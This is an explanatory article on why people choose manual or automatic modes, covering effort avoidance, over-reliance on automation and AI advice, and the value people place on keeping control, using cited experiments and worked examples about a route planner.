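# How people choose between manual and automatic modes, and whether saving effort leads them to rely on automation unchecked

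## What counts as a bias when people choose between manual and automatic modes

Many tools let a person either do a task step by step, in manual mode, or start a machine, often with one click, and let it finish the task, in automatic mode. A planner at a delivery firm, for example, may draw the day's route on a map stop by stop or press a button to have the software produce the complete route. Pilots face the same choice when they decide whether to fly by hand or engage the autopilot, and so do office workers who can write a summary themselves or ask a chatbot for one.

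People might press the button because it is easier, even when the resulting route is no better than the one they would have drawn, and then send the driver off without checking the route. Researchers in psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have studied parts of this idea for more than thirty years, and their findings conflict. The conflict is partly about facts and partly due to researchers using the word "bias" for different things.

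### Choosing a mode and checking the result

The planner chooses a mode and, if she presses the button, also decides whether to check the route before the driver leaves. She can get either decision wrong without getting the other wrong. Pressing the button and then spending two minutes looking for low bridges may be sensible. It is less sensible to press it when the software has old road data and then skip the check.

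*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an air crash in December 1995 that followed a failure to check. The crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, typed part of a navigation beacon's code into the flight computer and selected the first match on the list. The match was a beacon at Bogotá, well behind the aircraft. The computer began turning the aircraft towards it, and the aircraft hit a mountain. In this account, the crew's mistake was to select the first match without confirming which beacon it was, not to navigate by computer.

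The same report describes experiments that support keeping the two decisions apart. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture, with help from an automated detector. When students saw the detector's verdict before answering, their error rate was 0.27 on slides where the detector was wrong and 0.13 on slides where it was right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted as a tendency to rely on it too much. In other studies with the same kind of slides, students answered first, and at the end chose whether their own answers or the detector's would determine a reward. Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81% still chose their own answers. The studies differed in more than the timing of the verdict, so the comparison is indirect, but the results make it hard to describe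 the students as simply for or against the machine.

The usual vocabulary for such errors comes from Raja Parasuraman, then at the Catholic University of America, and Victor Riley of the Honeywell Technology Center. Writing in 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined "use" as the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation by the person operating it. "Misuse" is over-reliance: relying on automation where it would be better, on average, not to rely on it or to check it. The word carries no suggestion of wrongdoing. "Disuse" is neglect, or leaving automation off where using it would give a better expected result. (They added "abuse", for designers and managers who automate a job without regard to the people left working in it.)

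Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of misuse and one of disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Bender (2025) still applies the terms use, misuse and disuse to pilots' decisions about the autopilot. But misuse covers both a bad choice of mode and a failure to monitor, so the term alone does not show which of the two occurred.

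### The argument that saving effort leads to unchecked errors

Spelled out, the common expectation about the planner is an argument in five steps:

1. When two options pay equally well, people take the one that requires less effort.
2. The automatic mode requires less effort than the manual mode.
3. So people choose the automatic mode even when its result is no better.
4. Checking the result also takes effort, so people skip it.
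5. So the machine's errors pass through uncorrected.

Each step can be false even if the earlier ones are true. People may dislike effort and still draw the route themselves because they like being in charge of it. *To Do It or to Let an Automatic Tool Do It?* (Osiurak, 2013) reports experiments in which participants often favoured doing the work over watching a tool do it. People who choose the automatic mode may still check its output, and a planner who saves ten minutes of drawing could use that time to check the route. Even without a check, the number of errors that get through depends on how often the software makes them and whether the driver notices.

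Predicting that people will behave like this does not show that they are wrong to do so. If the planner presses the button to save herself work, whether that is a bias depends on what she gives up by pressing it.

### When pressing the button is the better choice

Let $p$ be the chance that a mode produces a good route, $V$ the value of a good route, and $e$ the effort that the mode costs, in the same units as $V$. With the subscripts $A$ for automatic and $M$ for manual, the planner does better to press the button when

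$$p_A V - e_A > p_M V - e_M.$$

The figures in this example are invented. A good route is worth 100. The planner's own routes are good 92% of the time and the software's 85% of the time. Drawing a route takes her 10 units of effort, and pressing the button takes none.

| | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good route | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Expected value of the route | 92 | 85 |
| Effort | 10 | 0 |
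| Expected value less effort | 82 | 85 |

The manual route scores 92 for quality and the automatic route scores 85. Counting effort lowers the manual score to 82 and leaves the automatic score at 85, so she would be right to press the button even though she draws better routes than the software does.

Rearranging the inequality gives the accuracy the software needs: $p_A > p_M - (e_M - e_A)/V$, which here is 0.82. The allowance for effort shrinks as the stakes rise. If a good route is worth 1,000 and the effort of drawing it still counts as 10, the software needs to be right more than 91% of the time, which it isn't, so she should draw the route herself. With the other figures unchanged, the two modes are equally good when a good route is worth about 143.

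In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) derived nearly the same rule for someone who sees an AI system's answer and can either accept it or work out the problem independently. A correct answer earns a reward $\gamma$, a wrong one incurs a penalty $\beta$, and working it out takes effort $\lambda$. The person does best to accept when $P_{AI} \ge P_H - \lambda/(\gamma + \beta)$, where $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the AI's and the human's chances of being right. The sum $\gamma + \beta$ corresponds to $V$ because it is the full difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer. A perfectly informed and rational person can therefore follow an AI that is less accurate than she is, though Holstein and colleagues still call this over-reliance.

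The invented figures set the effort of using the button at zero, which favors automatic. Real automation takes time to set up and to switch off. Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, notes that a computer multiplies millions of times faster than a person, but the time spent writing a program to multiply 28 by 34 would cancel that advantage. If setting up the routing software takes the planner 4 units of effort (options to pick, addresses to paste in), automatic falls to 81 and manual is again the better choice.

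Kirlik sought to explain an unexpected result from a laboratory simulation in which five people each flew a scout helicopter alone and repeatedly had to break off to type commands to four other helicopters. The experimenters expected them to engage the autopilot before typing and take back control afterwards, but nobody did. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, one hardly ever used it, and two switched between modes without regard to the typing. This looks less like poor strategy given that setting the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while a typing session lasted only 5 to 15 seconds and was sometimes urgent. The autopilot also flew at no more than 75% of the top manual speed and burned more fuel.

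Kirlik then computed the best policy with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing an action in each state of a system when what happens next depends only on the present state and action. When delays to the typing were heavily penalized, switching back and forth was worthwhile only if the autopilot took a second or less to engage. Otherwise it was best to stay in one mode throughout. Kirlik concluded that many of the participants may have acted appropriately. He could not prove it, because he had only five participants and could not measure the penalty for delay precisely. But an experimenter who ignored setup time would have recorded their behavior as disuse, even though it may have been appropriate.

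### Three standards for calling a choice biased

People show an effort-saving bias when they choose the mode that takes less effort even though it is the worse choice by some stated standard. They show a manual-control bias when they choose the manual mode even though the automatic one does at least as well for less effort. Both definitions need a standard, and the research uses at least three.

**The result of the task.** By this standard only the route counts, and the planner who presses the button has chosen 85 over 92. It suits people who live with the outcome and do none of the work, such as the firm's customers. Holstein and colleagues also apply this standard when they speak of over-reliance. In their experiment, 180 people classified distorted pictures with AI advice, and those on ordinary pay accepted the advice without trying the picture themselves about half the time. A second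 group, which had part of its pay moved into a bonus for correct independent answers on pictures where the AI was unsure, did so about a fifth of the time. The second group's accuracy was only slightly higher (65.3% against 64.3%), and its members completed fewer pictures on average in the five minutes allowed (23.6 against 25.4). Which group had the better result is therefore open to interpretation, because one was more accurate and the other completed more pictures.

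Someone who accepts an answer that turns out to be wrong has not necessarily over-relied on automation, though a cruder version of this standard counts every such case as over-reliance. A planner can have excellent reason to use software that is good 85% of the time and still sometimes get a bad route. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show that the cruder version also leads to contradictions. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who count accepted wrong answers in the same data often conclude that people rely on it too much.

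Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision maker who sees both recommendations and follows whichever has the higher expected payoff. Someone over-relies if she follows the AI more often than the ideal decision maker would when her own answer and the AI's differ. The framework separates this from failing to distinguish the cases where the AI's answer is the better choice from those where her own is. A planner might use the software on the right number of days but lose much of the possible payoff by choosing the wrong days, and telling her to trust it less would not help.

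Judged by **the chooser's own considered weighing of effort**, the planner with the invented figures makes no mistake, since 85 is higher than 82. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to students who can hand an essay to an AI system. In its model, some students knowingly do so although the AI's version is worse than their own, because they value the effort and time they save. They also weigh the knowledge they miss by not writing the essay, so a student who cares more about learning is less willing to delegate.

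Whether a choice counts as a bias also depends on considerations other than effort. Some students in the soldier-spotting studies said a reward should depend on their own performance because that was fairer. Fairness is a reason to rely on themselves, even if it may seem an odd one when a better detector is available, and a count of correct answers leaves it out.

This standard can excuse any choice, because if the planner is assumed to dislike drawing enough, pressing the button is always best. The standard is meaningful only if researchers measure the dislike of effort separately from the choice they want to explain, or if the chooser would stand by the trade once it was explained to her. The result also depends on whose $V$ goes into the formula. A planner on a fixed salary may lose very little when a van arrives late, so pressing the button can be sensible for her but bad for the firm.

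The planner can weigh everything sensibly and still choose the worse mode if her beliefs about how well each one performs are wrong. If she thinks the software produces a good route 85% of the time, she will use it over drawing the route herself, which produces a good one 82% of the time. But if the software's true figure is 80%, she would have done better by hand. Misjudging which option performs better is an appraisal error. In an intent error, she knows which option performs better and picks the other anyway.

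People's beliefs about an automated system affect whether they use it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who thought an AI system was more accurate were more likely to hand decisions to it. They revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) prescribes. An early wrong impression of the routing software could therefore persist over many routes.

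People can misjudge time and effort as well as accuracy. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one group predict how long tasks of less than five minutes would take with and without a chatbot, and had another group do them. The predicted saving was 55.7 seconds, but the actual saving was 7.5 seconds. The easiest tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, took longer with the chatbot (70.2 seconds on average, against 60.2 without it), largely because people had to write or paste in a prompt. The chatbot made the work feel easier by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, less than the 0.90 people had predicted. Someone who uses a chatbot to save time on an easy sum is therefore misjudging the time, though someone who uses it to avoid some thinking may get part of what they want.

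### How the standards come apart in one experiment

Researchers can apply all three standards to the same choice in experiments on reminders. Participants have to remember to do something a little later, and can either trust their memory or set a reminder. Setting a reminder involves handing over much less than a whole task, but it saves mental effort in the same way, and the experimenter can penalize it by awarding fewer points for items remembered with its help.

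In *Microstructural organization of superior longitudinal fasciculus and cingulum bundle support metacognition driven cognitive offloading*, a brain-imaging study, participants scored about 60% from memory and 96% with reminders. If an item remembered unaided earned 10 points, someone who cared only about points should be indifferent between the two methods when a reminded item earned about 6.3, since 0.60 × 10 roughly equals 0.96 × 6.3. Researchers compare this value, the optimal indifference point, with the actual indifference point, the value at which a participant uses the two methods equally. A participant who still sets reminders when reminded items earn only 5 points is giving up points.

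People typically set more reminders than would earn them the most points, according to the review *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*. Judged by their scores, this is a bias. But participants also tend to underrate their memories. If they were as forgetful as they believe, many of the extra reminders would be worth setting, so the error may lie in their beliefs. One experiment tested this by using easy practice and encouraging feedback to make a group overrate their memories. If false beliefs fully explained the bias, this group should have set too few reminders. They set fewer than before, but still too many.

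Participants therefore had some reason other than low confidence in their memories for using too many reminders. One possible reason is that they wanted to avoid the effort of remembering. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites earlier evidence that paying people for choosing well reduces the excess, as the formula predicts when the stakes rise and the effort stays the same. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* mentions that people may also prefer a steadier score to a higher average one, or may want to avoid looking stupid. If effort is the reason, a participant who gives up a point rather than hold one more item in mind has done worse at the task, but she has made a mistake by her own standards only if the point was worth more to her than avoiding the effort.

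## Effort as a cost people try to avoid

The first step in the argument about the planner is that people choose the easier of two equally rewarding options. Psychologists have believed some version of this since at least the 1920s. Clark Hull stated the best-known version, the law of less work, in 1943. Under this law, when two actions have brought the same reward equally often, an animal or person gradually learns to choose the one that takes less work. Hull was writing about physical effort, and so were most of the researchers who later tested the law.

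Drawing a delivery route is mostly mental work, so the law applies to the planner only if it also holds for thinking. Many writers assumed that it does. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1954 that effort is disagreeable "except in the area of our most intense interests", and others later described people as "cognitive misers". But *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) reports that nobody had tested the assumption directly. There was some evidence that people prefer simpler ways of solving a problem, but that might be because simpler ways can also be faster and lead to fewer mistakes.

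### Choosing between two decks of cards

Kool and colleagues designed the demand selection task to separate effort from time and mistakes. A participant chooses again and again between two options that pay the same but differ in how much thinking they require, and nobody tells her about the difference. In the first experiment the options were two decks of cards on a screen. Each of 43 people went through these steps 500 times:

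1. Choose a deck by pressing a key. A card from that deck turns over and shows a colored digit.
2. If the digit is blue, say whether it is less than five. If it is purple, say whether it is even.
3. The card turns face down again, and the next choice begins.

In one deck, the digit had the same color as the previous one 90% of the time, so participants could usually keep making the same judgment. In the other deck, the color stayed the same only 10% of the time, so they had to switch judgments on nearly every card. On average, participants chose the deck with fewer switches 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Of the 43 participants, 36 chose it more often than the other deck.

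Participants could not have been choosing the easier deck to leave early, because the experimenters had told them the session would last an hour however fast they worked. Avoiding mistakes does not explain the preference either, since the 14 people who made more mistakes on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. The 12 people who said they had noticed no difference between the decks in switching chose the easier one 71% of the time, so they were probably not just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

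The next four experiments changed the task or the way the options looked.

| Experiment | What the harder option required | Participants | Easier option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frequent switching between two judgments about digits | 43 | 68% |
| 2 | Frequent switching between two rules for responding to letters | 24 | 64% |
| 3 | As in 1, but with eight pairs of options that differed in look and position | 12 and 25 (two groups) | 67% and 61% |
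| 4 | Carrying a digit in subtraction problems | 16 | 73% |
| 5 | As in 3, after a separate test of how much switching slowed each person down | 19 | 67% |

In the second experiment, participants showed no preference for the easier option in the first five-minute run but a strong one by the third, which fits Hull's idea that people learn to choose it. The preference was stronger in people who found the work harder. In the fifth experiment, people who lost more time to switching in the earlier test tended to avoid switching more later (a correlation of 0.54, though among only 19 people).

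Individually, only 7 of the 16 people in the subtraction experiment and 7 of the 19 in the fifth experiment reliably preferred the easier option. The others' choices did not differ reliably from an even split.

In the first five experiments, people also took longer to respond on the harder option, so they may have been trying to save time rather than mental effort. The sixth experiment tested whether people would avoid effort even when doing so took longer. Participants played a game they could win by either filling or clearing a grid of 88 squares, a few squares at a time. The keys for adding and removing pieces swapped with the color of the pieces, which made it awkward to change strategy partway through. In most games the number of filled squares suddenly changed, so someone who had been filling the grid might find it almost empty and be able to finish faster by clearing it. People stayed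 with the slower strategy 43% of the time. At the start of a game, when they had no strategy to abandon, they chose the slower one 34% of the time.

A second group played the same game for 1 or 10 cents per completed grid. Their figures were 32% after a jump and 30% at the start, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Kool and colleagues concluded that mental effort is a cost that a reward can offset. A small reward was apparently enough, since the people who earned 1 cent behaved no differently from those who earned 10.

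### Putting a price on effort

The card decks show that people prefer less effort, but not how strongly. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured the cost of effort in money. Economists already used a method called discounting to measure how much less a reward is worth to someone who has to wait for it. Westbrook and colleagues applied it to rewards that people have to work for.

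Participants performed the N-back task, in which they watched a series of letters and indicated whether each one matched the letter shown N places earlier. The task gets harder as N rises. After practicing every level, participants chose between repeating the 1-back for a smaller sum and repeating a harder level for $2.00. The offer for the 1-back started at $1.00, rose each time they chose the harder level, and fell each time they chose the 1-back. The first change was 50 cents, and each later change was half the previous one.

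Suppose someone would be equally happy to do the 4-back for $2.00 or the 1-back for $1.30. Her six choices would go like this:

| Offer for the 1-back | Her choice | Next change to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 4-back for $2.00 | up 50 cents |
| $1.50 | 1-back | down 25 cents |
| $1.25 | 4-back for $2.00 | up 12.5 cents |
| $1.38 | 1-back | down 6.3 cents |
| $1.31 | 1-back | down 3.1 cents |
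| $1.28 | 4-back for $2.00 | up 1.6 cents |

The offer ends at about $1.30, so the extra effort of the 4-back costs her 70 cents ($2.00 − $1.30). The choices had real consequences, because participants afterwards repeated a level picked at random from among their choices and received the money for it. Their pay depended on keeping up their effort, not on their score, so they had no financial reason to avoid levels where they made more mistakes.

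The average participant aged 18 to 30 valued $2.00 for the 4-back the same as $0.98 for the 1-back, and so would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder level. The average participant aged 63 to 88 would give up $1.60. Participants gave up more to avoid harder levels, even after Westbrook and colleagues accounted for people's lower accuracy at those levels. Individuals ranged from those who took the 1-back at every offer to those who always took the harder level.

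A measurement of this kind could show whether the planner dislikes drawing routes enough to justify pressing the button, but it also casts some doubt on the arithmetic of her case, whose invented figures kept the effort of drawing a route at 10 units however high the stakes. In a second experiment, Westbrook and colleagues offered people either $1 or $5 for the harder levels. For the 3-back, participants discounted the $1 offer by 40 cents and the $5 offer by $1.93, so the discount for the same work rose almost in proportion to the reward. If this holds for larger sums and ordinary jobs, raising the stakes will do less to make people accept effort than the formula suggests. However, the sums here were small, and the 1-cent payments in the grid game had a large effect.

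### Why effort feels costly

Researchers disagree about what people are avoiding when they avoid mental effort, and the review *Cognitive Control* describes the question as still under investigation. It also cites evidence that people's ratings of effort, confidence and satisfaction are better predictors of whether they will repeat a task than the corresponding objective measures. An explanation therefore has to account for how effort feels as well as how hard a task is.

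One view is that mental work uses up a physical resource, and that people feel effort and perform worse as it runs down. If this were the whole explanation, a morning spent drawing routes would make the afternoon's routes harder to draw, regardless of what else the planner could be doing.

Other researchers explain effort in terms of costs and benefits, and say that people stop working on a task when something else becomes more rewarding or more pleasant. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* points out that these researchers disagree about which cost matters. The cost might be energy, or concentrating might be costly in itself. Kool and colleagues favored a view close to the second, and suggested that the cost comes from the mental control needed to switch tasks or hold things in mind.

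The third candidate is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a person gives up. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) proposed it in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* to replace the idea of a depleted resource. The mental processes that people need for demanding tasks can do only a few things at once, so using them for one task means not using them for another. On this account, the feeling of effort is "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of carrying on, a definition quoted in *When do we experience effort?*. That paper rejects cost-based accounts but grants that they can explain physical and mental effort in the same way.

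People nearly always have something else they could do, even in an empty room, because they can daydream. *Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort over a simulated workday, derives two predictions from this. A hard memory task should feel more effortful than an easy one, because it leaves less room for daydreaming and so has a higher opportunity cost. If the reward for finishing is fixed, people should also eventually put in less effort, because the balance of cost and reward gets worse the longer they work.

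The accounts differ in how hard they predict drawing a route will feel to a planner with other work waiting. On any of them, she has a reason to press the button, because she can use the time she saves. But on the opportunity-cost account, drawing the route should also feel harder than it would on a quiet afternoon. If the cost of concentrating is intrinsic, drawing it should feel much the same on both days. The card-deck experiments don't distinguish between these two accounts, because both predict that people would prefer the easier deck, which required less concentration and also left more room for daydreaming.

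### When people choose the harder option

In the first two experiments by Kool and colleagues, 6 of the 67 participants strongly favored the harder option. They may have liked demanding work, or they may just have liked that option's color or position. The third experiment therefore used eight pairs of options with different looks and positions, so that someone who wanted hard work would keep choosing the harder option but someone with a favorite color would not. None of its 37 participants favored the harder option as strongly as those six had. If people who seek out hard work were as common as the first two experiments suggested, the chance of finding none among 37 would be about 3%.

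Some people may still prefer harder work, but the pricing method could not have detected them because, as Westbrook and colleagues acknowledge, they never offered anyone a harder task for less money than an easier one. A participant who found the 1-back so boring that she would have paid to do the 2-back would appear in their data as having an effort cost of zero.

Outside the laboratory, many people do crosswords and Sudoku in their free time. Kool and colleagues compare them to weight lifters, who still find weights heavy but get something in return that outweighs the effort, such as a sense of competence. They anticipate the objection that this makes the law impossible to refute, since any choice of a harder task could be explained by some hidden reward. They answer that the law makes a clear prediction when such rewards are small or equal, and that the experiments tested it in those cases.

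In 2018 Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola argued that effort can also add value, so that people sometimes prize a thing because of the work it took. The combination of avoiding effort and valuing it is called the effort paradox. The idea that people value effort is difficult to tell apart from the weight-lifter explanation by watching what people do. Someone doing a crossword could copy the answers from the back of the book with almost no effort. If she does not, it may be because copying would not give her the sense of having solved it, or because the effort is part of what she values. In either case, she would have no use for a button that filled in the grid.

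How strongly people avoid mental demand also depends on the circumstances of the work. Devine and Otto (2021) report in *Making Progress on the Effort Paradox* that it changes when people are told about their progress.

### How strong the preference is

More recent experiments with larger groups found a weaker preference than the original ones. In *Switching Between Cognitive Control States?* (Ileri-Tayar, Bugg and Kool, 2026), students identified animals in drawings while ignoring an animal name printed on top. This took more concentration when the name didn't match the drawing. Both decks had equal numbers of matching and mismatching pictures, but in a run of 12 pictures, one deck switched between the two kinds twice and the other nine times. Students chose the deck with fewer switches 57.8% of the time, and 41 of 64 chose it more often than the other. They were about equally fast and accurate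 on both decks, so they gained little from the choice except less effort.

In another experiment, one deck had 10 matching pictures out of 12 and the other had 2. Students responded slightly more slowly on the deck with less distraction, but they chose it 56.6% of the time, and 54 of 86 chose it more often than the other deck.

The preference for less distraction disappeared in a third experiment, with 120 students. Ileri-Tayar and colleagues had made the differences between the decks smaller to vary distraction and switching together, and only 30% of choices led to any pictures. When they designed a new task with larger differences and had 70% of choices lead to work, the preference returned, at 56% to 61% depending on the pair of decks. They describe the effects as modest and suggest that choices based on a deck's appearance or position partly obscure them.

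The first step in the argument about the planner is therefore too strong. When two options pay the same and differ in little besides effort, people on average choose the easier one more often. Even in the experiments that found this preference, people chose the harder option between about a quarter and nearly half of the time, and some individuals showed no preference at all. Drawing a route and pressing a button differ much more in effort than two decks of cards do, so the preference for the easier option could well be stronger. But the people in these experiments did all the work themselves whichever option they chose. A planner who presses the button also hands over the decisions about where the van goes, and she may care about that as well as the effort.

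## Why people value keeping control

When the planner presses the button, she hands over control, a word researchers use for at least four things. The first is actual influence, meaning that if she moves a stop, the van goes somewhere else. The second is the feeling of causing what happens, which psychologists call the sense of agency. The third is the right to decide, which she keeps, for example, if the software proposes a route but no van leaves without her approval. She may have only the fourth, the option to take over through a manual mode that she hardly ever uses.

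She can have one of these without the others. For example, if she approves every route without reading it, she has the right to decide but almost no influence on where the van goes.

Control can be added to the earlier formula as one more term. Let $c$ be the value the planner places on keeping control. She now does better to press the button only when

$$p_A V - e_A > p_M V - e_M + c.$$

In the invented example, the automatic mode scored 85 and the manual mode 82, so she is right to draw the route by hand if control is worth more than 3 points to her. But suppose she places no value on control and believes that 96% of her routes are good, when only 92% are. The manual mode then seems to score 86, so she again draws the route by hand. Someone watching her could not tell whether she valued control or was overconfident. Accurate feedback might correct overconfidence, which is an appraisal error,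 but it would give her no reason to care less about control.

### Paying to bet on oneself

Economists use the term "control premium" for the money people give up to keep control. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured it by letting people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on participants' stated beliefs, betting on themselves had the higher expected payoff in 56.4% of choices, but they bet on themselves in 64.9%.

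An earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes the procedure. Each participant looked at ten logic questions from her own quiz and ten from her partner's, for 15 seconds each, and estimated the chance that the person taking that quiz would answer correctly. She then chose ten times between winning $20 if she got a particular question right and winning $20 if her partner got a different one right. For each choice, the screen showed her estimates for the two questions but not the questions themselves. Everyone took the quiz afterwards whatever they had bet on, so betting on the partner did not save any work.

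Every question was equally likely to come up in a bet, so people with accurate beliefs who wanted only money would have bet on themselves half the time. Given these participants' own beliefs, they would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.3% of the time, but they did so 59.9% of the time. Overconfidence explains about two thirds of the departure from 50%, and the control premium about one third. Another 22 people, who saw the questions but gave no estimates, bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, the same figure as in the published version. Perhaps, without numbers on the screen, they were less aware of what the choice would cost.

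The premium was modest, at 8% to 15% of what participants could expect to earn from a bet. When their two estimates were more than 20 percentage points apart, they almost always took the better bet. They mostly chose the worse bet when the estimates were within 10 points of each other. Of the 83 people who had a chance to give up expected money by betting on themselves, 26 did so at least once. Fifteen people did the opposite at least once, giving up expected money to bet on a partner they thought less likely to succeed.

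Asking for beliefs before the choice lets this design separate overconfidence from a wish for control, but only imperfectly. To reward honest estimates, the experimenters sometimes paid a participant according to her own answer and sometimes gave her a lottery ticket instead. A higher estimate raised the chance that her own answer would count, so someone who would rather depend on herself than on a lottery had a reason to exaggerate. As Owens and colleagues acknowledge, some of the apparent overconfidence may have been a wish for control.

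### Declining to delegate to an algorithm

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, offered people a computer algorithm instead of the human partner used in those bets. On each round, participants saw two shapes and picked the better one. In half the rounds a correct pick won £10, and in the other half a wrong pick lost £10. During practice beforehand, participants had been right exactly half the time, because the outcomes were random.

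Before each pick, the participant could hand the choice to an algorithm. The screen showed the algorithm's success rate and the fee it would take if it succeeded. An algorithm that was right 90% of the time but charged £5 was worth less than the £5 she could expect from picking a shape herself. The experimenters set the success rates and fees so that delegating was the better choice in half the rounds.

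The 50 participants in the analysis delegated in only about 29% of rounds. They kept the choice in 47% of gain rounds and 48% of loss rounds where delegating was better, but delegated in only about 5% of rounds where keeping the choice was better. These errors cost them about £0.70 in expected payment, whether they were playing for gains or trying to avoid losses.

To account for overconfidence, the researchers asked participants at the end how often they thought they had picked correctly. They report that these beliefs do not explain the reluctance to delegate. The evidence is good but not conclusive. The instructions told participants to look for rules, if there were any, and one overall estimate could miss someone who felt sure about particular pairs of shapes. Delegating also meant waiting about two seconds for the algorithm to "choose", which gave anyone in a hurry a small reason to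 avoid it.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also conclude that participants knew they were giving up money. If so, their decisions were intent errors when judged only by the payoff, though choosing for themselves may have been worth 70p to them.

### Taking skill out of the choice

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value the right to decide. Their game required no skill, so players could not be overconfident about their skill at it. A "principal" could keep a decision or pass it to an "agent". Whoever held it chose between two versions of a project and bought a chance of success, with a higher chance costing more points. Dice determined the result. "Effort" in this game was a number that players paid points to raise, so raising it did not require thinking harder.

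In one round, success under the principal's preferred version paid her 220 points and failure paid 100. Her best plan was to buy a 60% chance of success for 36 points, which gave her an expected 136 points. If she passed on the decision, the agent would pay for the chance of success but would probably choose the version that paid her only 190. She would then also expect 136 points if the agent bought a 40% chance:

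$$0.4 \times 190 + 0.6 \times 100 = 136.$$

Each principal stated the lowest chance of success at which she would let the agent decide. A principal who cared only about expected points would say 40%. A principal who insisted on 60% would keep a decision worth 136 expected points unless delegating it was worth at least 154.

People also differ in how they feel about risk and about the other player's earnings, so the researchers did more than compare expected points. Later in the session, they had each principal price the two prospects that her own choices had created, shown as plain lotteries with no mention of the game. If she had cared only about the payoffs, she should have priced them equally. On average, the 69 principals priced the lottery from giving up the decision 16.7% higher than the one from keeping it. Individually, 83% of them priced it higher and 16% priced it lower. They had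 evidently demanded extra payment for giving up the right to decide.

People might still have imagined they would be luckier if they were in charge. To test this, Bartling and colleagues offered to sell principals the right to roll the dice themselves, and 91% would pay nothing for it. Like the cost of effort, the premium on control grew with the stakes, roughly doubling when the stakes doubled. If that pattern extends to ordinary work, a planner may keep control of a route even when more money depends on it.

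Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose*, found a simpler way to remove any practical benefit of choosing, by offering each person two lotteries that the person liked equally well. They constructed each pair from ten choices the person had already made between lotteries, then measured what each of the 1,422 participants would pay to choose between the two themselves instead of having someone else choose for them.

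On average, people would pay 5% of the lottery's expected value to choose for themselves. Although 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose. The method depends on finding pairs that people actually like equally, but the average was similar (5.6%) among those whose earlier choices were highly consistent.

The average amount people paid to keep control fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person's choice. Part of what people pay for may therefore be freedom from other people's decisions, in which case they would mind a machine less. But the participants who kept picking shapes for themselves were turning down an algorithm, so people can want control even when no other person is involved. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) compared the desire for power, for independence from others and for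 self-reliance as motives in experiments in France and Japan. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. People who want to rely on themselves could object to software deciding for them as much as to a colleague doing so.

### How automation changes the feeling of control

The experiments above measure how much money people will give up for influence or the right to decide. Other researchers ask people how much control they feel they have, which can differ a good deal from how much they actually have.

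In Nakashima and Kumada (2020), *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, 27 young adults pressed a key to brake a circle moving across a screen. They knew the circle would sometimes stop regardless of what they did. It stopped automatically in 45 of every 60 rounds, and in the other 15 the key applied the brake a tenth of a second after they pressed it. After each round, participants rated from 1 to 100 how strongly they felt they had stopped the circle themselves.

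People generally rated their sense of control lower when the circle stopped automatically. Ratings on those rounds rose if the screen showed a target to stop in, or if the circle slowed down gradually instead of stopping abruptly. With both features, the difference between automatic and manual rounds was small enough that it could have been chance. The same features lowered ratings on the manual rounds, even though people really did have control then.

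Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, varied how much of an action a computer performed. In one experiment, 43 students earned a little money each time a balloon on a screen expanded, but lost the money for that balloon if it burst. The computer pumped the balloon, and the student pressed a key to stop it. Rounds differed only in how the pumping began, and students rated their control from 1 to 7.

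| How the pumping began | Average feeling of control |
|---|---|
| The computer started it at a random moment | 3.77 |
| The student pressed a key named by the computer, within two seconds of a prompt | 4.10 |
| The student pressed a key named by the computer, whenever she liked | 4.58 |
| The student pressed any key, whenever she liked | 5.12 |

In all four cases the student alone decided when to stop, the only decision that affected her earnings. Yet her feeling of control was 1.35 points lower in the top row of the table than in the bottom row. A reliable tool can also raise the feeling. In another experiment, the computer warned 51 students that a balloon was getting full. Their average rating of control was 3.46 when it gave the warning in 20% of rounds and 3.91 when it did so in 80%.

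Students also let the balloon grow larger in rounds where they reported more control. Chen and Zhang conclude that automation makes people more cautious by weakening their sense of agency. However, students gave their ratings after each round, so a long and successful inflation may have made them feel more in control.

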